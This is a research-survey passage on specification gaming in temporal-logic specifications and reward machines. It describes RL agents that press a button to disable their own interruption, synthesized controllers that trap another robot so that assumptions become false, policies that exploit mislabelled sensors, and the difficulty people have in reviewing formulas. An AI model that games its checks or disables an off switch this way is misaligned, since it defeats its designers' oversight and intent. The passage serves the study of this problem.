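A different experiment did detect an influence. Bacchiani trained 50 FrozenLake agents to reach the goal by way of the activation square and 50 to reach it without activating. Every agent learned its task, and the two groups visited clearly different squares. A statistical measure of the difference was 0.618, and chance alone would rarely produce a value above 0.026. This confirms that the measurement works, but it is an easy case because no agent could satisfy both objectives. The experiment doesn't show how much a typical clause influences training.

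### The off switch

Formulas can also correct a faulty reward. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a small warehouse in which an agent has to walk through a corridor to a goal. One square in the corridor has a 50 percent chance of interrupting the agent, which then stays there until the episode ends. The agent can take a detour to press a button that disables the interruption. The designers want an agent that neither seeks nor avoids interruption, so it should not press the button.

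Pressing the button earns more reward on average than taking the direct route. An agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each step, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. According to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), the direct route takes 8 steps and the detour to the button takes 12. An agent on the direct route gets 42 points if nothing interrupts it and −100 otherwise, which averages −29. An agent that presses the button always gets 38.

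Bacchiani trained agents in this environment with the formula

F goal ∧ G ¬button_pressed

With the task reward alone, 47 of 50 agents pressed the button, so they had no chance of satisfying the formula. With either of the rewards based on the formula, none of the 50 agents pressed it. These agents satisfied the formula half the time, the best possible result because the interruption stops them from reaching the goal in the other half.

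This is a clear success for the formula, but it depended on someone knowing about the button and forbidding it by name. If the designer had written only F goal, pressing the button would raise the chance of satisfying the formula from 50 to 100 percent. A designer might also try to express the purpose of the off switch directly:

F goal ∧ G (interrupted → G stopped)

This formula requires the agent to reach the goal and to stay stopped if anything interrupts it. The second clause was meant to protect the off switch, but the best policy satisfies it vacuously by pressing the button, which disables the switch. Nothing then interrupts the agent, so it satisfies the whole formula with certainty.

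### When is avoiding the trigger gaming?

Avoiding a rule's trigger is often the right thing to do. If a robot must mop up any water that it spills, the best robot never spills any and so satisfies the rule vacuously. It shouldn't have to spill water to show that it can mop.

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) studies a related problem, which it calls norm avoidance, in agents that learn to follow social or legal rules. One of its proposals distinguishes whether a rule stops applying because of the agent or because of outside events. A function returns −1 when the agent is responsible and 0 otherwise, so that training can discourage this behaviour.

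A robot's responsibility for a trigger's absence is useful evidence of gaming, since a robot can't be gaming a rule about fires merely because no fire broke out. But the careful robot is also responsible for the absence of spills, so responsibility alone isn't enough to identify gaming. It also depends on whether the designer wanted the trigger to remain possible.

The stricter formula from the vacuity test can help decide this, because it expresses what the policy did as a rule. The designer can then consider whether they would have been happy to give that rule.

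| Original rule | Stricter rule that the policy satisfies | Is it gaming? |
|---|---|---|
| After a spill, mop the floor | Never spill | No |
| After a call, come to the caller | Never let anyone call | Yes |
| After an interruption, stay stopped | Never let anything interrupt you | Yes |
| After activation, reset | Never activate | Only if activation serves a purpose |

In FrozenLake, whether avoiding the activation square counts as specification gaming depends on facts that the formula leaves out. If the square starts a dangerous machine that the agent has no reason to use, avoiding it is the safest course. If the designer put the square there so that the agent would perform an inspection, a policy that avoids it skips part of the job, and the designer should have required the inspection with F act instead of stating only what must follow it.

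Gaming is clearest when the output passes the check but is useless. *SpecRL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train language models to write program specifications, which an automatic verifier then checks. A model could write `ensures true`, which guarantees nothing about the result, or `requires false`, which no input can satisfy, so the guarantee never applies. The verifier would accept either one, and it can therefore score higher than a serious attempt that fails verification. To prevent this, SpecRL gives these trivial specifications a reward of zero. A filter that looked only for those exact words would miss `requires x > 5 && x < 3`, which is also impossible to satisfy. A thorough check has to establish that some input meets the condition.

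### A robot that charges for ever

A policy can also satisfy every part of a formula and still be useless. *Learning Optimal Strategies for Temporal Tasks in Stochastic Games* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot that plays against an adversary. Its formula is F G charging, which means the robot must always be charging from some point on.

The robot starts at an entrance, where it can choose "go up" or "go down". If it keeps choosing "go down", it will eventually reach a charger, but the adversary can then move it to a workspace where it can't charge, so in the worst case this strategy never satisfies the formula. If it chooses "go up", it has a 10 percent chance of getting stuck in a cell labeled "charging". Once there, it can't leave and the adversary can't move it, so it is certain to satisfy the formula.

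The best strategy is therefore the one that may trap the robot. Bozkurt and colleagues correctly present this as the solution to their formula. But people usually charge robots so that the robots can do something else afterwards, and a designer who had this in mind would regard the trapped robot as a failure. The vacuity test looks for parts of a formula that have no effect, so it would not detect that the designer left out the requirement to work after charging. The formula's only proposition is `charging`, and replacing it with "false" makes the formula impossible to satisfy, so the test finds nothing wrong.

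In a later case study, the formula does mention work. The robot must avoid a danger zone and either stay in the workspace while repeatedly charging and monitoring a region, or stay at a charging station for ever. In the first of three maps, the solution is to enter an inescapable charging cell outside the workspace. Here the vacuity test does flag the solution, because the formula still holds if we replace `workspace` with "false". Bozkurt and colleagues included the second option deliberately, so their robot isn't gaming the formula. But if another designer had added that option only as a fallback for a robot with a failing battery, a healthy robot could use it to avoid work permanently.

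## What if the policy can influence the assumptions or sensors the formula relies on?

A robot usually can't guarantee that it will do its job whatever happens around it. If it has to patrol two rooms with a door between them, for example, it will fail if the door stays shut for ever. The designer therefore assumes that the door keeps opening, and asks for a controller that satisfies

assumption → guarantee.

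This formula holds if the robot patrols both rooms or if the assumption is false, so a controller that can affect the door can meet its specification by keeping the door shut. Doing so satisfies the whole specification vacuously, not just one clause.

Ehlers, Könighofer and Bloem (2015), in *Synthesizing Cooperative Reactive Mission Plans*, describe a robot that has to patrol only if two reasonable assumptions hold, that a door always opens eventually and that it never opens while the robot is standing just inside. If the robot stands there for ever, the assumptions can't both hold, so it no longer has to patrol. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, compare this kind of behaviour to a football coach who promises to win a match as long as no player gets injured, and then injures a player in the last few minutes.

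### Two robots in a maze

Much of the research on this problem uses GR(1) ("generalized reactivity of rank 1"), a fragment of LTL. In a GR(1) specification, both the assumptions and the guarantees consist of conditions on the starting state, rules about what may happen from one step to the next, and goals of the form G F p, which require p to hold infinitely often. According to Ehlers and colleagues, this restriction lets reactive synthesis run in time exponential in the number of propositions, rather than the doubly exponential time required for full LTL.

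Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, give an example with two robots in a maze of six cells:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper row | Our robot's goal | Empty | Other robot's goal |
| Lower row | Other robot's goal and start | Empty | Our robot's goal and start |

Walls separate the upper and lower cells on the left and on the right, so a robot can change rows only in the middle column. In each round, the other robot moves first and ours responds. Each can move at most one cell and can't enter an occupied one. Our robot must visit both its goals infinitely often, which is impossible if the other robot parks in the middle. The designer therefore assumes that the other robot also visits both its goals infinitely often:

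(G F other_lower_left ∧ G F other_upper_right) → (G F upper_left ∧ G F lower_right)

The robots can satisfy both sides by taking turns. Ours waits until the other has crossed to the upper row and reached its goal, then crosses too.

Majumdar and colleagues gave this problem to slugs, a synthesis tool, and it produced a controller that does something else. Written as a program, the controller amounts to this:

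```
def block(obs):
    if obs.other == LOWER_LEFT:
        return step_towards(LOWER_MIDDLE)
    if obs.other == LOWER_MIDDLE:
        return WAIT
    return step_towards(LOWER_LEFT)
```

If the other robot hesitates at the start, ours moves into the lower middle cell and stays there, which traps the other robot in its corner. If the other robot crosses to the upper row, ours moves into the lower left cell and stays there, so the other robot can't return to its goal. The assumption is false in both cases, so the controller satisfies the formula.

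This is an especially clear case of specification gaming because it involves no neural network, training or software error. The tool derived the controller by logic, and the proof that the controller meets its specification is valid.

The exploit is also fairly easy to see in the code. `block` never refers to the upper left or lower right cells, which are the only places the robot is supposed to visit, and a reader who knows the task can notice this. The omission is harder to notice with a larger maze, which needs a larger controller, and with synthesis tools, which output tables of numbered states instead of tidy functions.

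### Ruling out controllers that block

Ehlers and colleagues argue that changing the assumptions doesn't work in general, because there can be many cases to fix and they are hard to find. For the patrol robot, one such change would be to allow the door to stay shut while the robot is standing beside it. Removing the assumptions isn't an option either, since the task is impossible without them.

GR(1) has a partial safeguard called strict implication, which forbids the system from breaking any of its step-by-step rules before the environment has broken one of its own. Bloem and colleagues give the example of a system that must grant every request at the next step. They assume that requests keep arriving forever, but that nobody repeats a request before receiving a grant. A system that never grants anything will therefore receive at most one request, which makes the assumption that requests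 keep arriving false. Strict implication rules out this strategy because the system breaks its own rule as soon as it ignores the first request. But if the designer requires a grant "eventually" instead of at the next step, no single step breaks the guarantee, and the system can again succeed by granting nothing.

Majumdar and colleagues instead add a requirement they call non-conflictingness. At every point in a run, the environment must still have some way to reach its goals infinitely often. A robot violates this if it parks in the lower left cell forever, but not if it waits there briefly. LTL can't express this requirement, just as it can't express non-vacuity, so the synthesis algorithm has to enforce it separately.

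They compared their algorithm with the usual one on mazes of different sizes:

| Maze (columns × rows) | Usual algorithm | Non-conflicting algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 | 10 states, under 1 second | 46 states, under 1 second |
| 3 × 10 | 34 states, under 1 second | 1,401 states, 8 seconds |
| 3 × 20 | 64 states, 21 seconds | 5,799 states, 201 seconds |
| 63 × 2 | 397 states, under 1 second | 14,259 states, 32 seconds |

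The usual algorithm produced a blocking controller every time. Majumdar and colleagues report that their algorithm was about ten times slower, although its worst-case running time grows at the same rate.

The blocking controllers are also far smaller, because obstructing another robot takes fewer instructions than taking turns with it. To check this explanation, Majumdar and colleagues let the other robot move two cells at a time and jump over the controlled robot, which made blocking impossible. In the maze with twenty rows, the usual algorithm's controller then grew from 64 states to 3,926, much closer to the non-conflicting controller's 6,000. A preference for small programs would have favoured the exploit here, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to make policies safer by keeping them short.

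Non-conflictingness also has a gap, because it requires only that the other robot have some way to reach its goals, and that way may be impractical. Suppose the other robot has to return to the lower left cell to recharge before it can go to the upper right. A controller that leaves only the direct route open meets this requirement but blocks the robot.

Ehlers and colleagues require slightly more. At every point, their controllers must leave open a future in which both the assumptions and the guarantees hold. In their example, a robot patrols a grid of 15 by 8 cells that it shares with a moving obstacle. The designer assumes that the obstacle will eventually move away if the two stay next to each other for long. Unless the robot was already very close to its goal, the ordinary controller made the robot trap the obstacle in a corner. A cooperative controller may corner the obstacle only temporarily.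 The complexity of synthesis remains singly exponential.

A designer can also look for the problem before building a controller. In *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications*, Maoz and Ringert (2016) call a specification non-well-separated if a controller can satisfy it by preventing the environment from meeting its assumptions. Their tool detects this and finds a core, a minimal set of assumptions that causes it. In the door example, the core would contain both assumptions about the door, since neither causes the problem alone. They tested the tool on 79 specifications and found that the problem was common.

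The check identifies the assumptions that need attention, but a person still has to decide how to change them. *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications* (Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert, 2024) offers a way to proceed without changing them. Its "kind" controllers never prevent an assumption from holding, even when the specification would allow it. The paper also provides faster ways to detect specifications that allow this.

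Cooperation is only one of four goals that Bloem and colleagues set for a good controller:

- Be correct: meet the guarantees whenever the assumptions hold.
- Don't be lazy: meet them as well as possible even when the assumptions fail.
- Never give up: if success isn't certain, still try to succeed.
- Cooperate: allow or help the environment to meet the assumptions.

Ordinary synthesis achieves only the first of the four goals that Bloem and colleagues describe, and none of the approaches they surveyed met all four. They illustrate laziness with a flight control system that must work as long as fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. When too many arrive, the assumption is false, and a controller that has met its specification may stop serving every plane. The controller did nothing to make the assumption false, so a check for blocking would not find the fault.

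Reinforcement learning can also lead to blocking. In *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints*, Wen, Ehlers and Topcu (2015) first compute a "permissive" strategy, which includes every way of satisfying the formula that depends only on the current state. A learner then chooses among these by reward, so it can't violate the formula to get more reward. But `block` depends only on the robots' current positions, so a permissive strategy for the maze would include it. If the reward penalised movement to save energy, the learner would have a reason to choose `block`, because it keeps the robot parked.

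### When the labels are wrong

Even if a policy can't affect the assumptions, it may be able to reach a state that the labelling function mislabels, and it would earn the same reward as if the label were correct.

Suppose the designer wants the cleaning robot to return to its dock and stay there. On the twenty-square loop, the dock is eight squares ahead of the robot, or twelve squares behind it. The robot acts for 100 steps and earns 1 point for each step that begins with `docked` reading true. The search considers two programs:

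```
def go_forward(obs):
    if obs.docked:
        return WAIT
    return NEXT

def go_back(obs):
    if obs.docked:
        return WAIT
    return BACK
```

Now suppose that somebody leaves a mat on the floor, and the camera's software always labels it as the dock. The scores depend on where the mat is:

| Position of the mat | Score of `go_forward` | Score of `go_back` |
|---|---|---|
| No mat | 92 | 88 |
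| Five squares ahead | 95, parked on the mat | 88 |
| Five squares behind | 92 | 95, parked on the mat |

If the mat is ahead, the search selects `go_forward`, which it would also have selected with a perfect camera, so the robot reaches the mislabelled square by accident. If the mat is behind, the search selects `go_back`, which would have lost if the labels had been correct. The search selected this policy because it takes the robot to the mislabelled square.

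A designer can test whether label errors influenced the choice of policy by correcting the labels, repeating the search, and checking whether it selects a different policy. Correct labels are easy to get in a simulator, but for a real building, people may have to check recordings.

Reading the programs helps less, because the text of `go_forward` contains no sign of the fault, as with `sweep` on the glossy tile. `go_back` takes the long way round, which is a small clue, but only a reader with a map would notice it. Neither program refers to the mat. If the policy also received its position as an input, the search might produce a condition such as `if obs.square == 15: return WAIT`. That would be easier to question, because square 15 has no role in the task.

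The camera is wrong about one square in twenty, so it is 95 percent accurate across the room. A camera that errs at random on 5 percent of readings, wherever the robot is, has the same accuracy but is much harder to exploit under this reward. With that camera, staying on the dock would earn an average of 0.95 points per step, and staying anywhere else would earn 0.05. How much a policy can gain from a sensor's errors therefore depends on whether the policy can choose to be where they occur, which an accuracy figure doesn't show.

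Random errors are easy to exploit, however, if one false label is enough to satisfy the formula. Suppose the formula is F docked and each step has a 5 percent chance of a false `docked` reading. A robot that never moves then has a 1 − 0.95ⁿ chance of satisfying the formula within n steps, which is 64 percent after 20 steps and over 99 percent after 100. If the run never ends, the robot is certain to satisfy it.

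### Agents that misjudge their own progress

Labels can also mislead a policy without affecting its reward. A policy usually relies on them to work out the reward machine's current state, such as whether the robot already has the coffee. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studied agents that had to estimate this state from imperfect detectors, while their training rewards came from the true labels.

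They compared three ways of making this estimate. The "naive" method treats whichever label seems more likely as certain. Independent belief updating keeps a probability for each machine state, but treats every reading as new evidence. Temporal dependency modelling predicts the machine's state from the whole history, so it can learn that repeated readings of the same thing add no new evidence.

| Task | Naive | Independent updating | Temporal dependency modelling |
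|---|---|---|---|
| Dig up gold and take it to a depot | Digs up worthless iron pyrite nearby and takes it to the depot | Digs repeatedly in the same places | Digs in several places, then goes to the depot |
| Fetch a package without running a red light | Reverses through the junction, even on red | Waits for green | Waits for green |
| Finish the chores in a kitchen, then leave the house | Enters and finishes them | Wanders about outside the kitchen | Enters and finishes them |

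In the gold task, the agent assigned a 60 percent chance of gold to a square that held pyrite, and the naive method rounded this estimate up to certainty. For another square, the estimated chance was 30 percent. With independent updating, digging there twice raised the estimate to 51 percent, and digging k times raised it to 1 − 0.7ᵏ. But the square either contains gold or doesn't, so digging again should have left the estimate at 30 percent.

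The kitchen agent made the same mistake without doing any work. Each of the three chores had a one-third chance of being done already, and the agent couldn't see which were done until it went in. Each step outside counted as another chance that a chore was done, so after t steps the estimate for each chore was 1 − (2/3)ᵗ. After ten steps, this is 98 percent per chore, or about 95 percent for all three if we treat them as independent. The true chance that all three were done at the start was 1 in 27, or about 4 percent.

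In the traffic task, the agent had only a forward-facing camera, so it couldn't see the light while reversing. The light was red less than half the time, so the naive method concluded that the agent had not run a red light.

These behaviours weren't specification gaming, because the agents earned nothing for delivering pyrite and still received the penalty for running a red light. They only look like exploits, even though the reversing car seems to be avoiding its own camera. Li and colleagues proved that the detector's quality doesn't change which behaviour is best in their setting, because the rewards depend on the true labels. A bad detector only makes the best behaviour harder to learn.

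That protection would disappear if the designer calculated the rewards from the detector's output. With the naive method's labels, pyrite would earn the same 1 point as gold. Each move subtracts 0.02 points, so a nearby square of pyrite would be worth more than distant gold. Reversing through the junction would avoid the penalty for a red light and take less time than waiting for green. The reward would then favour the behaviour in the table, and a better learning algorithm would produce it more reliably. Designers of real robots often have no source of true labels, so this is probably the more common situation outside a laboratory.

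A readable policy would expose some of these mistakes, but only to someone who understood the sensor. For example, a program might contain this loop:

```
while chance_of_gold < 0.9:
    dig()
```

On the square with an estimated 30 percent chance of gold, the loop would dig seven times and then stop. The code would be correct if each dig were an independent trial. The mistake is in how another part of the system updates `chance_of_gold`.

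A policy's influence over its sensors can also be useful. In another task, a robot car had to touch a pillar of a particular colour. The detectors' output was most uncertain when the car was near the distance at which a touch began to count. The agents learned to drive closer, which removed the uncertainty. Because the reward depended on a real touch, the agents had an incentive to make their labels more accurate.

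Li and colleagues also used GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, to label images of the traffic task, and it was nearly as effective as a detector trained for that task. However, they measured this on journeys by a random policy, which has no tendency to seek out labeling mistakes. A detector can do well on such a test and still have a blind spot that a trained policy would find. For two of the tasks, they kept training the detectors on data from the policy as it learned. This is a sensible precaution because it tests the labels in the places the policy actually visits.

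*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) introduced Prob-IRM, which learns the reward machine from noisy labels instead of requiring the designer to supply it. Prob-IRM records sequences of labels along with how uncertain they are, then searches for a machine that explains as many of the more certain sequences as possible. When a new run contradicts the current machine, Prob-IRM learns another one. It performed about as well as methods with hand-written machines, and better than a neural network that tracked the history without a machine.

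As in Li and colleagues' experiments, the environment signals whether the agent has really reached its goal, so false labels can't earn the main reward. But Prob-IRM also guides the agent with extra rewards based on its estimate of the machine's state, so a labelling error can affect the reward during training as well as the agent's decisions. If the learned machine is also wrong, a person who reads it to learn the agent's task will get a mistaken description.

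## Can people and tools tell whether a specification is right?

Researchers often recommend formal specifications because people can read them. Raha et al. (2022), for example, describe LTL formulas as typically easy for people to interpret. To catch specification gaming, however, a reader must not only put a formula into words but also decide whether any behaviour that satisfies it would be unwelcome. This can be harder than checking a program, because a deterministic program does one thing in each situation, while a formula may allow thousands of different runs.

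### An experiment with capture the flag

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, looked at 25 papers that claimed formal specifications were interpretable. None had tested the claim on anyone other than its authors, so Siu and colleagues tested it on 62 adults, mostly from the general public but including some formal-methods researchers.

The specifications used signal temporal logic (STL), a relative of LTL for measured quantities, in which each temporal operator has a time window. For example, G[0,20] (distance > 1) means that the distance stays above 1 from step 0 to step 20. Each participant judged 30 specifications for a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding red players, who never moved. Participants saw the starting map and a specification, and chose one of three answers:

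- The specification is valid, because every plan that satisfies it wins the game.
- It is invalid, because no plan can satisfy it.
- It is invalid, because some plan satisfies it and still loses.

The third answer describes a specification that a policy could game. Participants averaged 13.6 correct answers out of 30, or 45 percent, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among three answers would give 33 percent.

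Siu and colleagues presented the specifications as raw formulas, as indented English text with every symbol spelled out, or as decision trees. Participants tended to prefer the text, but their accuracy did not differ significantly between the three formats, so unfamiliar symbols can't have been the only difficulty. The specifications contained 17 to 49 symbols, and neither their length nor their nesting had a significant effect.

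Half of the specifications were valid, and participants judged these correctly more than half the time. They misjudged most of the specifications that allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias and suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan. For specification gaming, approving an invalid specification is more dangerous than rejecting a valid one, because the approved specification has a loophole.

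Expertise helped only a little, with a correlation of 0.28 between familiarity with formal methods and the score. The 13 participants who knew the field well were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong. Siu and colleagues point out that such experts rarely check specifications by hand, and that auditors or quality inspectors, who look for broken rules, might do better.

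All the participants were new to the task, and engineers who know their own system would probably do better. But the experiment was easier than real reviewing in one important way, because the intended objective was simple and the participants knew exactly what it was.

### Does it help to work through examples?

In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, a follow-up from the same laboratory, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve these results by making people test each specification. The study had 55 participants and used a simpler game, in which one agent had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming too close to a red player. Participants could answer only "valid" or "invalid", so guessing would give 50 percent accuracy.

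One group read each specification and answered. A second group first had to draw paths that satisfied the specification, either three winning paths before answering "valid" or one losing path before answering "invalid". A third group did the same, but software rejected any path that broke the specification.

| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Read the specification | 62% | 20 minutes |
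| Drew paths without feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew paths with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, but drawing paths took almost twice as long. These figures exclude eight people who gave up on the task.

A specification is invalid if even one path that satisfies it loses, so three winning paths don't prove that it is valid. Participants who wrongly approved an invalid specification were especially likely to have drawn paths that satisfied it. They understood the rules well enough to follow them but didn't find a way to follow them and lose. In the group without feedback, 34 percent of the paths did not satisfy the specification.

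One participant described a better approach, which was to look for ways to game the specification: "I imagined my robot was 'suicidal' and was trying to get tagged." Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to do this, or building software that does it automatically.

### Common mistakes in temporal logic

People also misunderstand the operators themselves. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues began studying this after two of them attended a robotics talk that introduced LTL with a mistake neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. For *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), they asked students and researchers to translate between English and LTL. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues later surveyed more students and the attendees of a research symposium for *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*. The first three rows of the table come from *Little Tricky Logic*.

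| Group | Wrong when writing a formula | Wrong when describing a formula |
|---|---|---|
| Logic students, 2021 | 47% | 23% |
| Researchers, 2021 | 28% | 15% |
| Logic students, 2022 | 47% | 24% |
| Students of autonomous agents, 2023 | 21% | 16% |
| Students of autonomous agents, 2024 | 25% | 16% |
| Symposium attendees, 2023 | 34% | 20% |
| Embedded-systems students, before a lecture on LTL | 66% | 48% |
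| Embedded-systems students, after the lecture | 63% | 39% |

The groups answered different questions, so the rows are only roughly comparable. The embedded-systems students, for example, got harder questions after their lecture. But every group made more mistakes when writing formulas than when describing them. Even at the symposium, which was about temporal logic for finite runs, about a third of the formulas people wrote were wrong.

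The most common mistake in the earlier study's writing task was leaving out "always". Suppose the cleaning robot's designer wants it to drop items only at the dock, and writes `drop → dock` instead of G (drop → dock). Without the G, the formula applies only to the first step. `churn` collects an item on its first step, so it satisfies the formula meant to rule it out, even though it then drops dirt on the floor 50 times.

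*A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) found the same mistake among users of a free online tutor. About 254 people answered 2,261 questions, 23 percent of them incorrectly. Confusion about "always" was the most common misconception, accounting for 29 percent of the wrong answers.

When reading formulas, people had particular trouble with "until". About half of the 2021 students thought that p U q could hold even if q never happened. Others thought that p had to stop being true when q happened. A talk by Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026), *Eventually, Understanding*, illustrates the second mistake with a robot whose motor is on until it reaches its destination:

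motor_on U at_destination

This formula allows the motor to keep running after the robot arrives. A reviewer who thinks it requires the motor to stop will approve it, even though a policy that leaves the motor running will satisfy it.

### Specifications written by language models

If people are worse at writing formulas than at reading them, a language model could write the formulas instead. *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) took this approach with reward machines. GPT-4o received a description and a picture of each task. It wrote the reward machine, the Python code for the labelling function, and an English instruction for each machine state. A second model criticised the drafts over several rounds, and a person could approve or correct them.

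Agents trained with the reward machines earned nearly perfect rewards in three grid worlds with keys, locked doors and several rooms, while agents trained by the other methods made no progress. However, the agents trained with reward machines also received the environment's own reward, which they could earn only by completing the task, so they had an incentive to finish even if the reward machine had a loophole. A designer who uses a language model because no reward exists yet would not have this safeguard.

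Creus Castanver and colleagues also had several open language models write specifications for 1,000 tasks and had another language model judge whether they were correct. Larger models did better, and one model was better at writing reward machines than the labelling code.

This measures whether the judge agrees with the writer. It doesn't measure how many of the specifications an agent could satisfy without doing the task. Suppose the labelling code for "picked up the blue key" checks only whether the agent is next to the key:

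```
def has_blue_key(env):
    return env.distance(env.agent, env.blue_key) <= 1
```

An agent could earn the reward by standing beside the key. A judge might notice this, but it could also accept the code because the function has the right name and returns true whenever an agent picks up the key. A more reliable test would search for runs where the reward machine reaches its final state before the agent has finished the task.

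*Designing FSMs Specifications from Requirements with GPT 4.0* (2026) describes a stricter test for finite-state machines. The researchers compare each machine the model writes with a correct one, look for inputs that make the two respond differently, and give the model those inputs to repair its machine. They warn that this process may never produce a correct machine. The test also requires a correct machine to begin with, which a designer with a new task doesn't have.

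Language models also write contracts for verified code. A contract states which inputs are allowed and what must be true of the result. In Dafny, Verus and Lean, a computer can check a proof that a program meets its contract, but this check doesn't detect a contract that is too weak. For example, a contract for sorting might require only that the result be in order. A verifier could prove that GenProg's sorting program, which always returns an empty list, meets this contract.

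One way to measure a contract's strength is to take an input with a known answer, alter the answer in several ways, and count how many of the wrong answers the contract rejects. The table shows this for the input [3, 1, 2].

| Output | Contract: in order | Contract: in order, with the same items as the input |
|---|---|---|
| [1, 2, 3] (correct) | Accepts | Accepts |
| [] | Accepts | Rejects |
| [1, 1, 1] | Accepts | Rejects |
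| [3, 2, 1] | Rejects | Rejects |

The first contract rejects one of the three wrong answers, and the second rejects all of them. This test can find contracts that look reasonable but are too weak, which SpecRL's rule against trivial specifications would miss. The result depends on which wrong answers the tester thinks of.

### Asking about examples instead of formulas

A person who can't judge a formula may still be able to judge a particular run. The talk by Prasad and colleagues gives two possible translations of "the red light is on in exactly one state, not necessarily the first":

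- r ∧ F G ¬r
- ¬r U (r ∧ X G ¬r)

A computer can find runs that satisfy one formula and violate the other. A run where the light is on for the first two steps and then off forever satisfies only the first formula. A run where the light is off, then on for one step, then off forever satisfies only the second. Anyone who understands the English sentence can see, without knowing any logic, that the second run is the right one.

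Prasad, Austen and colleagues, in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, built a tool called PICK that works this way:

1. A language model writes several candidate formulas, typically about four.
2. PICK finds two examples that help to tell the candidates apart.
3. The user accepts or rejects each example, or says that they are unsure.
4. PICK eliminates any candidate that has disagreed with the user twice.
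5. The process repeats until one candidate remains, with at least one accepted example in its favour, or none remain.

In their experiments, novices who used PICK did as well on LTL as people with training. According to the talk, participants with almost no knowledge of LTL needed a median of 8 judgements for three candidates and 13 for nine.

If PICK eliminates every candidate, the user learns that something is wrong. The language model may have misunderstood the request, or the user may not have decided what they want. Prasad and colleagues argue that even a perfect language model would leave questions about what the user wants unanswered. For example, no model can tell from the words "North America" alone whether a user wants to include the Caribbean.

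People also make mistakes when they judge examples. In early trials with text patterns, PICK eliminated a candidate after a single disagreement, and many participants had no candidates left. Requiring two disagreements made this less common.

*Automating Requirements Formalization* (Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues, 2026) describes ARTEMIS, a system that asks fewer and easier questions. A language model first rewrites each requirement in a restricted form of English that has a fixed translation into logic. ARTEMIS then asks about one part of the requirement at a time, so each example involves only a few variables. For instance, it might ask whether a warning about sensor limits applies only the first time the aircraft exceeds a limit or every time.

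ARTEMIS also chooses examples that eliminate about half of the remaining candidates, whichever answer the user gives. With 16 candidates, this takes about 4 questions, while an earlier method that compared candidates in pairs could need 15. On five sets of real requirements, ARTEMIS's translations were 1.57 times as accurate as those of existing systems. For requirements with more than ten candidates, it reduced checking work by a factor of 2.5 on average.

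*NeuroSTAR* (2026) also looks for runs on which candidate formulas give different results, and uses them to improve the candidates. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) learns a formula from a teacher who labels runs and answers questions in ordinary language. The method found the right formula with few questions in every benchmark test, but the researchers have not yet tested it with human users or incorrect labels.

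### What examples can't reveal

Examples can't always identify a formula, however many the user judges. *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples (full version)* (2026) studies which formulas a finite set of labelled examples can single out. Suppose the intended formula is "eventually p", and the user accepts many runs in which p happens and rejects many in which it never does. If p happens by step 50 in every accepted run, the formula "p happens by step 50" also fits all the answers. Accepting a run in which p first happens after step 50 would rule out that formula, but one with a later deadline would still fit. A tool can therefore use examples to rule out only the alternatives included in its search.

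The tutor's list of misconceptions is one source of alternatives. Each misconception has a rule for changing a correct formula into one that a confused person might write, such as removing a G. Prasad and colleagues suggest adding formulas made in this way to PICK's candidates. Applying the rules in reverse could also help find mistakes. If a designer has written `drop → dock`, a tool could add the missing G and then look for a run that satisfies only one of the two formulas. It might show the robot collecting an item and dropping it in the middle of the room, and a designer who rejected that run would discover that the original formula wrongly allows it.

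A more serious problem is that an example shows only the propositions in the formula's vocabulary. In the warehouse with the off switch, suppose the formula is `F goal` and the examples list only whether `goal` is true. A run in which the agent disables the switch then looks like any other successful run, except that it takes four steps longer, so the user would accept it. If the camera mistakes a mat for the dock, the example will list `docked` as true while the robot is parked on the mat. Showing the user a recording or simulation of the whole run would help in both cases, but the user would have far more to look at.

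### Can any controller satisfy it?

Some checks don't need a person to judge examples. One tests whether a specification is realizable, meaning that some controller can satisfy it whatever the environment does, within the stated assumptions. Suppose the shared printer's two clients must still never hold grants at the same time, but each must now get a grant one step after every request. If both make requests at once, no controller can meet both requirements. The check will find this contradiction before anyone builds or trains a controller.

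The designer could fix the problem by allowing grants to come later, or by assuming that the clients never make requests at the same time. Both changes make the specification easier to satisfy, but the realizability check doesn't show whether they weaken it too much, since a specification that requires nothing is always realizable. The maze specification from Majumdar and colleagues was realizable too, and the controller that satisfied it trapped the other robot in a corner.

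Designers who rely only on this check may therefore keep weakening a specification until it passes, and so create opportunities for gaming. Tests for vacuity and for assumptions that a controller can break are meant to catch specifications that are too weak, so it makes sense to repeat them after each weakening.

### The case for writing it down

Supporters of formal methods can reply that a short formula is at least explicit, so people can debate its content, test it and reuse it. Creus Castanver and colleagues similarly say that people can easily inspect and refine their reward machines. Siu and colleagues don't reject formal specifications, but they recommend showing people example runs alongside a specification, and asking which of several specifications is right instead of whether a particular one is.

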